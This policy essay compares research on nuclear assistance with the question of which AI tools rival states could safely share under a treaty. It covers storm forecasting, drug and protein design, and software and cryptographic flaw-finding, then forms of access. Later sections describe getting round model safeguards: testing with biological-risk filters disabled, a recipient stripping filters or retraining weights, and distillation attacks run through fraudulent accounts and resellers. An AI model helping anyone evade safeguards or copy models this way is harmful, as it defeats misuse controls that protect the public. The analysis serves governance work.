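Early statistical work on nuclear assistance left out the IAEA's programme, although it was the most widely available source of help. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) filled this gap with data on the programme's national projects from 1972 onwards. Brown and Kaplow expected some projects to make weapons cheaper to pursue, and weapons programmes therefore more likely. To test this, they separated fuel-cycle assistance (help with uranium mining and processing, fuel making or reactors) from all other assistance.

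The models cover 1972 to 2000, and the main ones use 4,241 observations, each of one country in one year. Fuel-cycle projects are associated with a higher chance that a state seeks nuclear weapons. When the number of these projects rises from 0.7 to 4.1, the predicted probability of a weapons programme rises from 0.14% to 0.75%.

That is a fivefold increase in a very small risk. If these are yearly risks and they stayed constant for a decade, a state's chance of starting a weapons programme in that time would rise from about 1.4% to 7.3% with the extra projects.

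The effect is much larger for a state that already has reasons to want a bomb. For a state like Iran in 2000, Brown and Kaplow estimate an increase of 12 percentage points. The two results are compatible because, in many models of this kind, extra aid multiplies a state's odds of starting a programme by a fixed amount, so the same aid adds more risk for a state whose risk is already higher. If the multiplier is about 5.4, a state that starts at 0.14% reaches 0.75%, but a state that starts at 3% reaches about 14%. A supplier would therefore learn more about the risk by considering which state wants the reactor than by looking at the average effect of reactors.

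Other projects, such as those in medicine and farming, have a negative coefficient in the full model. States with more of them were, if anything, less likely to pursue weapons, after accounting for the states' other characteristics. This may reflect the different priorities of governments that ask for many health projects, rather than an effect of the projects themselves. Still, the result does not support the idea that all nuclear assistance is dangerous.

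### Whether aid prompts programmes or programmes seek aid

In Brown and Kaplow's reading, fuel-cycle help leads some governments to decide to build a bomb, because having trained engineers and a working uranium industry makes one cheaper. But help and weapons programmes would also be correlated if governments decided to build a bomb first and asked for help for that reason. Cutting off aid would prevent weapons programmes only if aid was a cause of them.

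Lagged models address part of this problem by comparing a state's behaviour in one year with the help it received in earlier years. This rules out links caused by aid requested after the recorded start of the weapons programme. But governments rarely announce a decision to seek a bomb, so researchers have to date it from later evidence. Suppose a leader privately decides to seek a bomb in 1975, requests help with uranium processing in 1976, and sets up a weapons laboratory in 1980. A data set that records 1980 as the start would show aid preceding the programme by four years, even though the leader made the decision before requesting the aid.

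The IAEA's medical and farming projects are not associated with weapons programmes. They would be if governments planning a bomb had asked for more of every kind of help, so general enthusiasm for nuclear technology is unlikely to explain the link between fuel-cycle help and weapons programmes. This only partly rules out reverse causation, because a government that wanted a bomb could have asked specifically for fuel-cycle help.

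The programme's small size is another reason for doubt. Iran received $15.6 million between 1997 and 2007, or about $1.4 million a year, for all projects. That is a small fraction of the cost of building enrichment plants and reactors, so the number of projects may partly reflect a government's interest in nuclear technology. But training can be worth far more than it costs, and an open civilian project gives a government a respectable reason to recruit physicists and buy equipment.

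The models are also used to explain very few decisions to begin a weapons programme, fewer than a dozen in thousands of country-years. The states usually thought to have begun programmes between 1972 and 2000 are Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, North Korea, Iraq and Iran, though some lists add or drop a few.

A made-up example shows how much such a result can depend on one case. In it, 400 of 4,241 country-years have a lot of fuel-cycle help, and three of six weapons programmes begin in those 400. The yearly risk is then 0.75% with a lot of help and 0.08% without it, a ratio of nearly ten to one. If a historian finds that one of those three governments began its programme before the help arrived, the ratio falls to about five to one. Brown and Kaplow's models account for much more than this example does, but they are still limited by the small number of weapons programmes.

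A supplier has reason to be wary of a request for fuel-cycle help, whether such help leads states to pursue weapons or states that already want weapons are the ones that ask for it. In the second case, the request is itself evidence that the state wants weapons. Similarly, if Velden turned down medical tools and kept asking for help with chip design, Ostra would have evidence of Velden's aims.

### Materials, training and contacts in three countries

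Civilian help can support a weapons programme by providing equipment and materials, by training people, or by introducing them to foreign experts and suppliers. Syria, North Korea and Pakistan are examples of these three ways, respectively, although much of the help came from outside the IAEA's programme.

Syria's clearest misuse of IAEA help was minor, and its alleged weapons work depended on a different supplier. In the 1990s the IAEA helped Syria build a pilot plant at Homs to purify phosphoric acid. Phosphate rock contains some uranium, and the plant produced uranium concentrate as a by-product. Inspectors later learned that Syrian scientists had used some of this concentrate in undeclared experiments at a research reactor near Damascus, but the quantities were small and far short of what a weapon would need. The alleged weapons work centred on a building at Dair Alzour, which Israel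 bombed in 2007 and which the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. The United States said that North Korea had helped build it.

North Korea gained mostly from training. From 1956 it sent scientists to the Soviet Union's international research centre at Dubna, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union supplied a research reactor. North Korean engineers later built a larger reactor, which produced the plutonium for the country's first weapons. They based it on a design that Britain had made public, but few countries had people who could build such a reactor. North Korea also received technical help from the IAEA, to which it belonged from 1974 to 1994, and it still owes $39,712 for that help, according to the agency's accounts for 2024.

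Munir Ahmad Khan worked for the IAEA in Vienna for more than a decade, and Pakistan's programme benefited from the contacts he made there with reactor specialists and officials from around the world. In 1972 he became head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, just as the government was deciding to seek a bomb. Yet the most important transfer came from outside any aid programme. A. Q. Khan, who was no relation, worked for a Dutch engineering company that had access to European centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and stricter screening of IAEA projects would not have stopped him.

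This list includes only countries known or suspected to have sought weapons, so it can show how help was misused but not how often. Well over a hundred countries have received the same kinds of help, and almost all used it to treat patients, control pests or run reactors.

### Help from other governments

Two larger bodies of statistical work examine direct help from one government to another. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that states with more of these agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, particularly when they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that even routine help matters, because it gives a country people and equipment that make a bomb look feasible. A leader who had no interest in weapons when signing an agreement may come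 to want them because of a war or a hostile neighbour.

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) links the spread of nuclear weapons to a much narrower kind of help. This "sensitive nuclear assistance" means help designing a weapon, substantial amounts of bomb material, or plants that can make that material. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, while ordinary civilian help had no comparable effect. France's aid to Israel is the standard example. In the late 1950s France agreed to provide a reactor at Dimona, and French companies also helped build an underground reprocessing plant there.

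Fuhrmann and Kroenig disagree partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, and a government can sign one without receiving a reactor. Kroenig counts deliveries, but only of technology that few countries would request without at least considering a bomb. This makes it harder to tell whether the help led states to want a bomb or went to states that already wanted one, although it leaves little doubt that the help was useful.

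Brown and Kaplow's result falls between Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's. Kroenig would not have counted much of the fuel-cycle help in their data as sensitive, since the IAEA stopped helping with enrichment and reprocessing in 1977. If their result is right, Kroenig's category leaves out some help that matters, and Fuhrmann's conclusion is too broad because, unlike their data, it doesn't separate uranium projects from medical ones.

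Philipp Bleek's work supports neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. Bleek used hazard models, which estimate how likely an event is at each moment if it has not happened yet. According to Hymans, some of these models link civilian help to a lower chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek did not believe civilian help could have this effect and suspected that the models had left something out. Alexander Montgomery obtained a similar result and was more willing to accept it.

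### How help can hold a weapons programme back

To explain that result, Hymans disputes the assumption in most proliferation research that a country gains whatever its suppliers give it. Hymans argues that this assumption ignores decades of research on technology transfer to developing countries. Imported equipment often stood idle there because suppliers could not or would not pass on the practical knowledge that comes from using it, and a reactor is likewise not much use to a government whose engineers cannot run it well.

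International cooperation also changes what those engineers want. A weapons programme needs talented people to spend years on secret work that much of the world condemns. In terms Hymans borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, scientists can remain loyal to the government's plans, use their voice to argue against them, or exit by taking a job elsewhere. Help from abroad makes voice and exit easier, because scientists who have studied abroad and know foreign colleagues have other choices.

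Hymans tests this idea on Yugoslavia. Under Tito, it received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when there were few controls on how recipients used it. If civilian help reliably brought states closer to a bomb, it should have done so there. According to Hymans, scientists with international ties instead became less willing to follow the government's plans, and their individual decisions sped up the programme's collapse.

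This is good evidence that help can weaken a weapons programme, but it comes from one country. Yugoslavia was more open than most communist states, and its scientists could leave. North Korea controlled its scientists far more tightly, so it gained skills by training them abroad with little risk of losing them. Hymans accepts that the argument applies to many developing countries but not all. By this account, cooperation is safest with governments that let their scientists travel and argue, and these may not be the governments that worry suppliers most.

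Better records of what happened to trainees would help settle the question. GAO found that the IAEA did not systematically check whether former fellows still lived in their home countries or still worked on peaceful projects. GAO considered this a security gap because a fellow might have moved to a weapons programme. The lack of records also makes it hard to know how many fellows took jobs in countries such as the United States or Germany and never returned home.

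In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller gives a different reason why civilian programmes may restrain governments. He accepts that nuclear power gives a state more technical ability to make a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, because foreign governments watch the industry closely. It also makes sanctions a stronger threat, since a country that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose. Using evidence from 1954 to 2000, Miller finds that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than other states.

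Taiwan fits this explanation well. It built several American-designed power reactors and relied on the United States for their fuel and for its own defence. When American officials found signs of weapons work in the 1970s, they threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan agreed to stop its reprocessing work. The United States intervened again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist told the CIA about the weapons programme. Taiwan's need for American protection would probably have mattered even without the reactors, so the case cannot show how much the fuel supply contributed.

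### Where the findings conflict

| Work | What it examines | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements between governments | More agreements go with more weapons programmes, especially in threatened states |
| Kroenig | Help with weapon design or bomb material | Recipients are more likely to acquire weapons |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects | Fuel-cycle projects go with weapons programmes, but other projects do not |
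| Bleek | Civilian assistance | No support for Fuhrmann or Kroenig, and a negative link in some models |
| Hymans | Yugoslavia's nuclear programme | Foreign ties weakened the programme |
| Miller | Nuclear energy programmes | No significant increase in states seeking or acquiring weapons |

Several of these findings can be true together. A state might receive help with uranium mining for years without ever operating a power station, and so gain skills but not the dependence that Miller describes. Another might have a dozen power stations and no interest in making its own fuel. Brown and Kaplow would count the first state as a recipient of fuel-cycle help, but Miller would not count it as having an energy programme.

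The works also explain different events, the start of a weapons programme and its completion. Starting is mainly a political decision, whereas finishing also takes technical skill, money and time. Nuclear assistance could encourage a government to start by making a bomb look affordable, and the foreign ties of its scientists could then cause the programme to fail. Brown and Kaplow's result and Hymans's would then both occur in the same country.

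Fuhrmann's and Bleek's findings are harder to reconcile, because both study how ordinary civilian help affects the chance that a state acquires weapons. So few states have acquired them that the result can depend on how a researcher dates a programme, which countries count as seeking weapons, and which other variables the model includes. Neither study is strong enough to show that ordinary help was a major cause of the spread of nuclear weapons, or that it was harmless.

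The evidence against sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology is much stronger because it includes specific cases as well as correlations. Several states have built a bomb using such technology from abroad, and Iran built up its stockpile of enriched uranium with centrifuges derived from A. Q. Khan's designs.

Miller's argument for sharing reactors depends on the recipient continuing to need its supplier. A country that buys its fuel from abroad can lose that supply within a few years if it starts a weapons programme. Once the country can enrich its own uranium, the reactors still give it a reason to employ nuclear engineers, but its supplier has much less to withhold.

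## Which narrow tools would be dangerous to share

Nuclear suppliers eventually restricted the sharing of enrichment and reprocessing technology, because both processes produce bomb material directly. An AI treaty would also need to restrict what members share, but an AI tool can be dangerous in two ways. Velden might use it to cause harm, for instance by designing a poison, or to build the general system that the treaty bans. Many tools pose one danger but very little of the other, so members would have to test for each separately.

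### A test for each danger

The risk of direct harm depends on what the tool would let a hostile recipient do that it could not do already. A tool that lets a small team do the work of a national laboratory adds far more to a recipient's abilities than one that repeats what is in textbooks. The risk also depends on how well potential victims could protect themselves. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on better defences because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

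Examiners would have to run this test with the tool's safeguards off, since a state that holds its own copy may be able to remove them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test of a general-purpose OpenAI model. With OpenAI's biological-risk filters disabled, the model scored higher than any earlier model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks.

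A tool poses the second danger if it would reduce the time, computation or staff that a state needs to build a banned system, or help the state hide the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would likewise restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. To measure a tool's effect, examiners could give two groups of engineers the same small, legal training task, let one group use the tool, and compare how much computation each needed. They would also have to account for anything supplied with the tool, such as training code, chips to run it on and visits from the supplier's engineers. In Gan's example, tools that helped a secret programme catch up one month sooner did more harm than good, so even a small effect should count against a tool.

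The danger of sharing a tool would depend on the recipient. A chip-design tool is dangerous in Velden, which has engineers and might have factories. Pelos, a small country with neither, could do little with it except pass it on.

### Storm forecasting

Weather models are about as safe as a valuable AI tool can be. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a model that predicts the path, strength and wind structure of tropical cyclones. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that normally takes about a decade. DeepMind worked with the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and other weather agencies.

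An extra day's warning lets a government evacuate a coast that it otherwise could not. A navy could use the forecasts too, but navies already have good ones. The model would also contribute very little to a banned system, because it only takes in measurements of the atmosphere and predicts later ones. Forecasts from models of this kind need only a few chips, so Velden could not use the model to justify asking for a large cluster.

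A storm forecasting model is a weak bargaining offer because Velden can get one without a deal. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) announced that the company was releasing the model openly to researchers worldwide. Ostra could still offer things that don't come with the download, such as radar stations, training for forecasters and a promise of future versions. These may be worth more than the model to a poor country on a coast prone to cyclones.

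### Diagnosis and drug discovery

A tool that looks for tumours in X-rays also poses little danger of either kind. Drug-discovery tools are harder to classify, even though they are medical too. A model that predicts whether a molecule will poison a patient can also help someone design poisons, as researchers showed when they used one to generate VX and thousands of other toxic candidates.

OpenAI launched a drug-discovery model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026. According to The Decoder, organisations using it must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. These conditions suit a drug company, where the main worry is a rogue employee, but they would work less well for Velden, because the government that vouched for the users might be planning the misuse.

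OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a later version of GPT-Rosalind, covers biological and chemical hazards, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to help improve AI. OpenAI has reason to examine a medical product this broadly, because GPT-Rosalind is an adapted general model. A drug-discovery tool trained only on molecules would need testing for biological and chemical hazards much more than for its ability to improve AI.

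The benefit to Velden would also come slowly. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that when GPT-Rosalind appeared, no drug designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large human trials that usually precede approval. Velden's ministers might therefore value the tool less than Ostra expected, and losing it would not hurt patients until years later.

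### Protein design

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so being able to design proteins that bind to a chosen target is very useful. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general models can do this by reasoning and writing code.

*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. In the second round, GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 bound, as did 179 of 272 for five antibodies used as treatments.

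The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported a 19% success rate. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap would matter little to a state with a good laboratory. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, the laboratory would need to test about 26 designs at OpenAI's rate, or 15 at RFdiffusion's, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Before such tools existed, researchers often screened tens of thousands of candidates.

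The same skill could help someone design a harmful protein. Binding to a target is only one step towards a medicine or a weapon, and a user still has to make, test and deliver the protein. Those remaining steps are a much bigger obstacle for a lone amateur than for a government. A specialised protein model is therefore a serious risk on the first test if Velden is hostile, but it would hardly help Velden train a general system.

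### Software and cryptographic flaws

Tools that find flaws in software and cryptography are the most dangerous of the four. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic had held back from public release, found an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

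HAWK's security depends on a difficult problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody was using the scheme yet, so the discovery put no one at risk.

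The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

In a second project, Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster. AES protects much of the world's data. The full cipher remains secure, because the attack covers only seven of its ten rounds of scrambling and is far from practical. Still, a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Anthropic had also found that the model could discover and exploit mistakes in almost any software it examined, which is a more immediate danger than a new attack on a cipher.

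Mythos Preview would do badly on both tests. A hostile state could use it to break into hospitals or power grids, and a model that can do original mathematics in a team of agents could also do AI research.

| Tool | Direct harm | Help with a banned general system |
|---|---|---|
| Storm forecasting | Low | Low |
| Diagnosis from scans | Low | Low |
| Drug discovery, specialised model | Moderate to high | Low |
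| Protein design, specialised model | Moderate to high | Low |
| Drug or protein design, adapted general model | High | High |
| Finding software flaws, general model | Very high | High |
| Chip design | Low | High |

These ratings are rough judgements and assume the recipient is a capable rival. They also treat each tool separately, although tools can be more powerful together. GPT-Rosalind can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, and GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models in its first round of protein tests. If Velden had secretly kept a general model, each specialised tool it received from Ostra might make that model more useful.

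### When the best tool is a general model

The protein and cryptography results are a problem for a tool-only treaty because both came from general models, which the treaty would forbid Ostra to use or share. What Ostra could offer would then depend on how good the specialised alternatives are.

Narrow tools are excellent at weather forecasting, and they need not be large. GraphCast, a leading weather model of 2023, took about 10^22 operations to train, far below the 10^24 cap in the superintelligence agreement. Narrow tools are still competitive in protein design, but general models are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark of protein shapes, while a newer internal OpenAI model met the benchmark's requirements with 43.7% of its designs, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%. That result has not been tested in a laboratory, and RFdiffusion is old by the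 standards of the field. But Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* that new versions of Claude also beat specialised models at predicting the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins.

Specialised models may have to grow to keep up. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so it would already have needed an exemption from the cap.

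The main specialised tools for finding software flaws are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. One free fuzzing service had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2023. But a fuzzer can't devise a new attack from the literature on lattices. No specialised tool is known to match Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, and there may never be one, because the work drew on so many different skills.

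A ban on general models would partly solve this problem by removing the competition. If nobody may use GPT-6.2, a good specialised protein model is again the best one Velden can legally use. But many specialised models are already public, so Ostra would have to offer unreleased ones or new ones trained under an exemption.

Developers can also make a narrow tool out of a general model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with GPT-4b micro, a small model it trained further on proteins. But an adapted model may keep much of its general ability. According to heise, GPT-Rosalind beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in one biology benchmark, which suggests the two are not very different.

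One of the works that Hatz reviews concludes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that inspectors need to be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones on technical grounds. A storm model easily meets this test because it cannot take a question about chip design as input. A chatbot that declines such questions should fail, because Velden might recover the missing ability with a little extra training.

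Ostra could also share results instead of tools. Before the ban took effect, it could use its general models to repair widely used software, propose drug candidates and work out the structures of unfamiliar proteins. Velden would receive the finished work, which is much harder to repurpose than the model that produced it. Ostra could release the results year by year so that it always had something to withhold. But they would lose value as software changed, and they would not address diseases that appeared later.

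Members could instead keep one general model under joint control and share what it produced. That would be a large exception to the ban, since whoever controlled the model would have the ability everyone else had given up.

### Whether defence can be shared without attack

A tool that finds flaws in Velden's power grid would make Velden safer, and Ostra might be glad to help. But attackers could use the same tool, because they also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and build attacks on them can help defenders but also calls for stronger safeguards. Astra is a general model that reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

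Restricting the tool to Velden's own software would protect Ostra less than it seems, because both countries probably run many of the same operating systems and open-source libraries. A flaw in Velden's copy of a shared program would also be in Ostra's.

Sending repairs without the tool is safer, though an attacker can learn from a repair where the flaw was. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with such a model could study a repair and attack machines that haven't yet received it. Some hospital scanners and factory controllers go years without an update.

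AI companies currently deal with the problem by choosing their users. OpenAI says it can reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities of GPT-5.6 for "trusted defenders". A bank's security team may deserve that trust, but in many governments the people who protect networks work alongside those who attack foreign ones. Velden could honestly describe its agency as a defender and still use the tool for espionage.

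A head start would help Ostra more. Suppose a shared library contains 100 serious flaws and a thorough search finds 80% of them. If Velden gets the tool first, it finds 80 flaws Ostra does not know about. If Ostra searches and repairs first, 20 remain, and an equally good but independent search by Velden finds 16. Velden would probably find fewer with the same tool, because it would miss many of the flaws Ostra missed. An attacker may need only one flaw, so the head start does not make sharing safe. It also helps only if Ostra installs the repairs, and Anthropic says people are already struggling to check and fix all the bugs that models discover.

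Checking can be slow even for specialists. Mythos Preview took a week to find its attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Ostra might receive reports of flaws faster than anyone could repair them if it shared the tool with ten countries.

The safest thing to share is review of software and standards that nobody uses yet. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, then published it in July and informed the US standards body's public mailing list at the same time. The designers lost a promising scheme, but no user lost any data. Ostra and Velden could review new standards together in the same way, and both would benefit.

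An attack on a cipher already in use would be much harder to handle. Members could replace the cipher, but spies who had stored old messages could still read them. Ostra would have a strong reason to keep such an attack secret, and so would Velden if it discovered one with Ostra's tool.

Cooperation on defence also requires each side to reveal its weaknesses. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technologies requires close technical contact and a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Scanning Velden's military networks would require similar trust, which rivals are unlikely to have. They could start by scanning civilian software whose code is already public.

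### How far the nuclear comparison carries over

Brown and Kaplow contrast fuel-cycle projects with aid for medicine or farming, which suggests that suppliers should judge aid by how far it is from the forbidden technology. On the second test, this principle applies quite well to AI. Chip design and training methods correspond to fuel-cycle aid, and storm forecasting corresponds to farming aid such as pest control.

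The categories used in nuclear aid are a misleading guide to which AI tools are safe to share. Medicine was a safe category in nuclear aid because a radiotherapy machine cannot enrich uranium. But some medical AI tools are among the most dangerous to share, because knowledge of how to heal the body overlaps with knowledge of how to harm it. Under an AI treaty that copied the nuclear list of safe subjects, members could share a drug-discovery model without the careful testing it needed. They would have to judge each tool by what it can do rather than by its field.

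A tool's uses can also change after its supplier has approved it. A power reactor keeps roughly the same capabilities for decades, and converting it to another purpose takes visible construction. But Velden could retrain a model in private, connect it to new software or give it a different goal. The researchers who found the VX molecule only had to make a model reward toxicity instead of penalizing it.

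Model weights also differ from the reactor Canada supplied to India because they can be copied. If Ostra supplies one set, Velden can make a thousand copies at almost no cost, give one to an ally, or lose one to a thief. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware-based controls. Ostra would therefore have to consider everyone who might eventually obtain the tool, including terrorists whom Velden would never willingly help.

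Inspectors would also have much less to measure. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. A copied model leaves no such trace. Afina and Lewis conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

That conclusion is too broad for a treaty that limits large training runs, because inspectors can count chips. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, but few factories make them, and a large cluster uses a lot of electricity. Counting chips helps with the second danger, since Velden needs many of them to train a general system. It does little about the first, because Velden could run a specialised protein model on hardware that no inspector would notice.

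AI also improves too quickly for a single approval to be reliable, even for the three or four years that an IAEA project usually lasts. In a third of that time, language models went from failing at basic ciphers to finding a flaw that experts had missed. A tool might look harmless when Ostra approved it and become dangerous once someone found a better way to use it.

Afina and Lewis prefer the model of a drug regulator, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. For shared tools, this would mean starting with a few users, watching for misuse, and repeating both tests whenever the tool or the technology around it changed. If a tool failed a later test, Ostra could refuse to supply the next version, but it could not recall the copies Velden already had.

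## How the form of access changes what the recipient gains

Ostra cannot take back a model once Velden has a copy, but it can let Velden benefit from a model without giving it a copy. Suppose Velden suffers outbreaks of a mosquito-borne fever, and Ostra has a protein-design system that could help produce a vaccine. Ostra could ship the finished vaccine, let Velden's scientists use the system over the internet, or send engineers to help Velden build its own system. Velden might get the same vaccine each way, but it would gain very different abilities.

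### From a vaccine to a visiting engineer

Dennis and colleagues divide AI benefit sharing into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources for developing them. Proceeds are the most flexible because the recipient can spend them on whatever it needs most. Access to AI systems saves the recipient the cost of developing them. Resources, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods, let it build its own systems. A crate of vaccine doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, but it would come last in a rough ranking of transfers by how much ability they give the recipient.

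| What Ostra provides | What Velden can do | What Ostra can see | Whether Ostra can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished vaccine | Protect people from one disease | How many doses it ships | Only by stopping later shipments |
| Answers on request | Make and test designs for approved targets | Every target | It can refuse new requests, but Velden keeps the designs |
| Hosted access | Design proteins for any target the filters allow | Every request and result, unless the system hides them | It can end access at once, but Velden keeps the results |
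| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the tool | Nothing without inspections | No |
| Computing power | Run or train models | A fair amount on Ostra's cloud, little on Velden's own chips | Yes for cloud access, no for chips |
| Training methods | Build similar tools, and perhaps other models | Nothing without inspections | No |
| Staff | Learn to build, repair and extend the tool | A good deal while they are there | It can recall the staff but not what they taught |

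In 2022 South Korea approved a vaccine of this kind against Covid-19. It uses a protein particle that American researchers had designed by computer. Velden's chemists could work out the structure of such a protein, but they would learn little from one design about how to produce the next.

If Velden instead sends requests, Ostra's staff run the system and return, say, ten candidate proteins for each target. Someone can examine every request before the system runs, so requests for toxins are easiest to refuse under this arrangement. It is also slow, since a team that can assess five requests a day might serve a few research institutes but not a pharmaceutical industry.

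Hosted access removes that bottleneck. The system stays on Ostra's computers, but Velden's scientists use it directly, so they can try a thousand variations in an afternoon and learn from the failures. Software has to do most of the checking. If Velden had the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could do the same work in private and remove the filters.

Whether computing power gives Velden more than the weights would depends on the form of access. Velden could train anything on chips in its own buildings, whereas Ostra can adjust or withdraw cloud access. Dennis and colleagues also distinguish cloud services that rent out bare machines from those that provide ready-made tools. A ready-made protein-design service would give Velden much less freedom than the weights. On bare machines, Velden could install any software, including code for training a forbidden model.

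The value of training methods depends on what else the recipient has. Pelos could learn every detail of how Ostra trained its system and still have no chips to train one on. Velden has chips and engineers, so the methods might be the most valuable item on the list for Velden, and parts of them would apply to models unrelated to proteins.

Visiting staff bring knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a training run failed and what fixed it. They also let Ostra see inside Velden's laboratories. But the people they train may not stay. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Such departures would disappoint a government trying to build an industry, but they might reassure a supplier.

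Direct harm becomes much harder to prevent once Velden has the weights, because it can use the tool for any target without anyone knowing. Most of the help towards building a banned general system comes from chips, methods and staff. Transferring these would also do the most for a state that fears depending on its supplier.

### Settings that the supplier can adjust

Hosted access can be generous or very restricted. Ostra could host its latest protein system or one from two generations ago. It could filter out certain targets, watch requests as they arrive or review them once a month, and limit how fast the system runs or how many copies Velden can use at once. It could also decide how much to reveal about the system's design.

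Sharing an older generation of models is safer, partly because Ostra has had longer to find out what can go wrong with them. It also preserves Ostra's lead. But freely available protein models keep improving, so an older model is a useful offer only if Ostra's best systems are well ahead of the public ones.

A limit on how fast Velden can send requests does little to stop a single dangerous one. If Velden wants one toxin, it needs only one good answer. Limits work better against misuse that takes many requests, such as screening thousands of variants of a toxin or copying the tool itself.

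### Copying a model through its answers

Velden may not need the weights to reproduce much of what a hosted system can do. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model can have much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost, though it is not an exact copy. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

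With the protein system, Velden would submit many targets, save the designs that came back, and train its own model on the pairs. It could also test the designs in a laboratory and train only on those that worked.

Most of the public evidence about large-scale distillation comes from American companies' complaints about Chinese ones. OpenAI made such a complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

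Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The reported numbers then rose. In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that the Qwen laboratory of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, and part of the increase may be traffic that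 Anthropic recognised only later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to weapons development, and the only case involving the company's most capable models was distillation.

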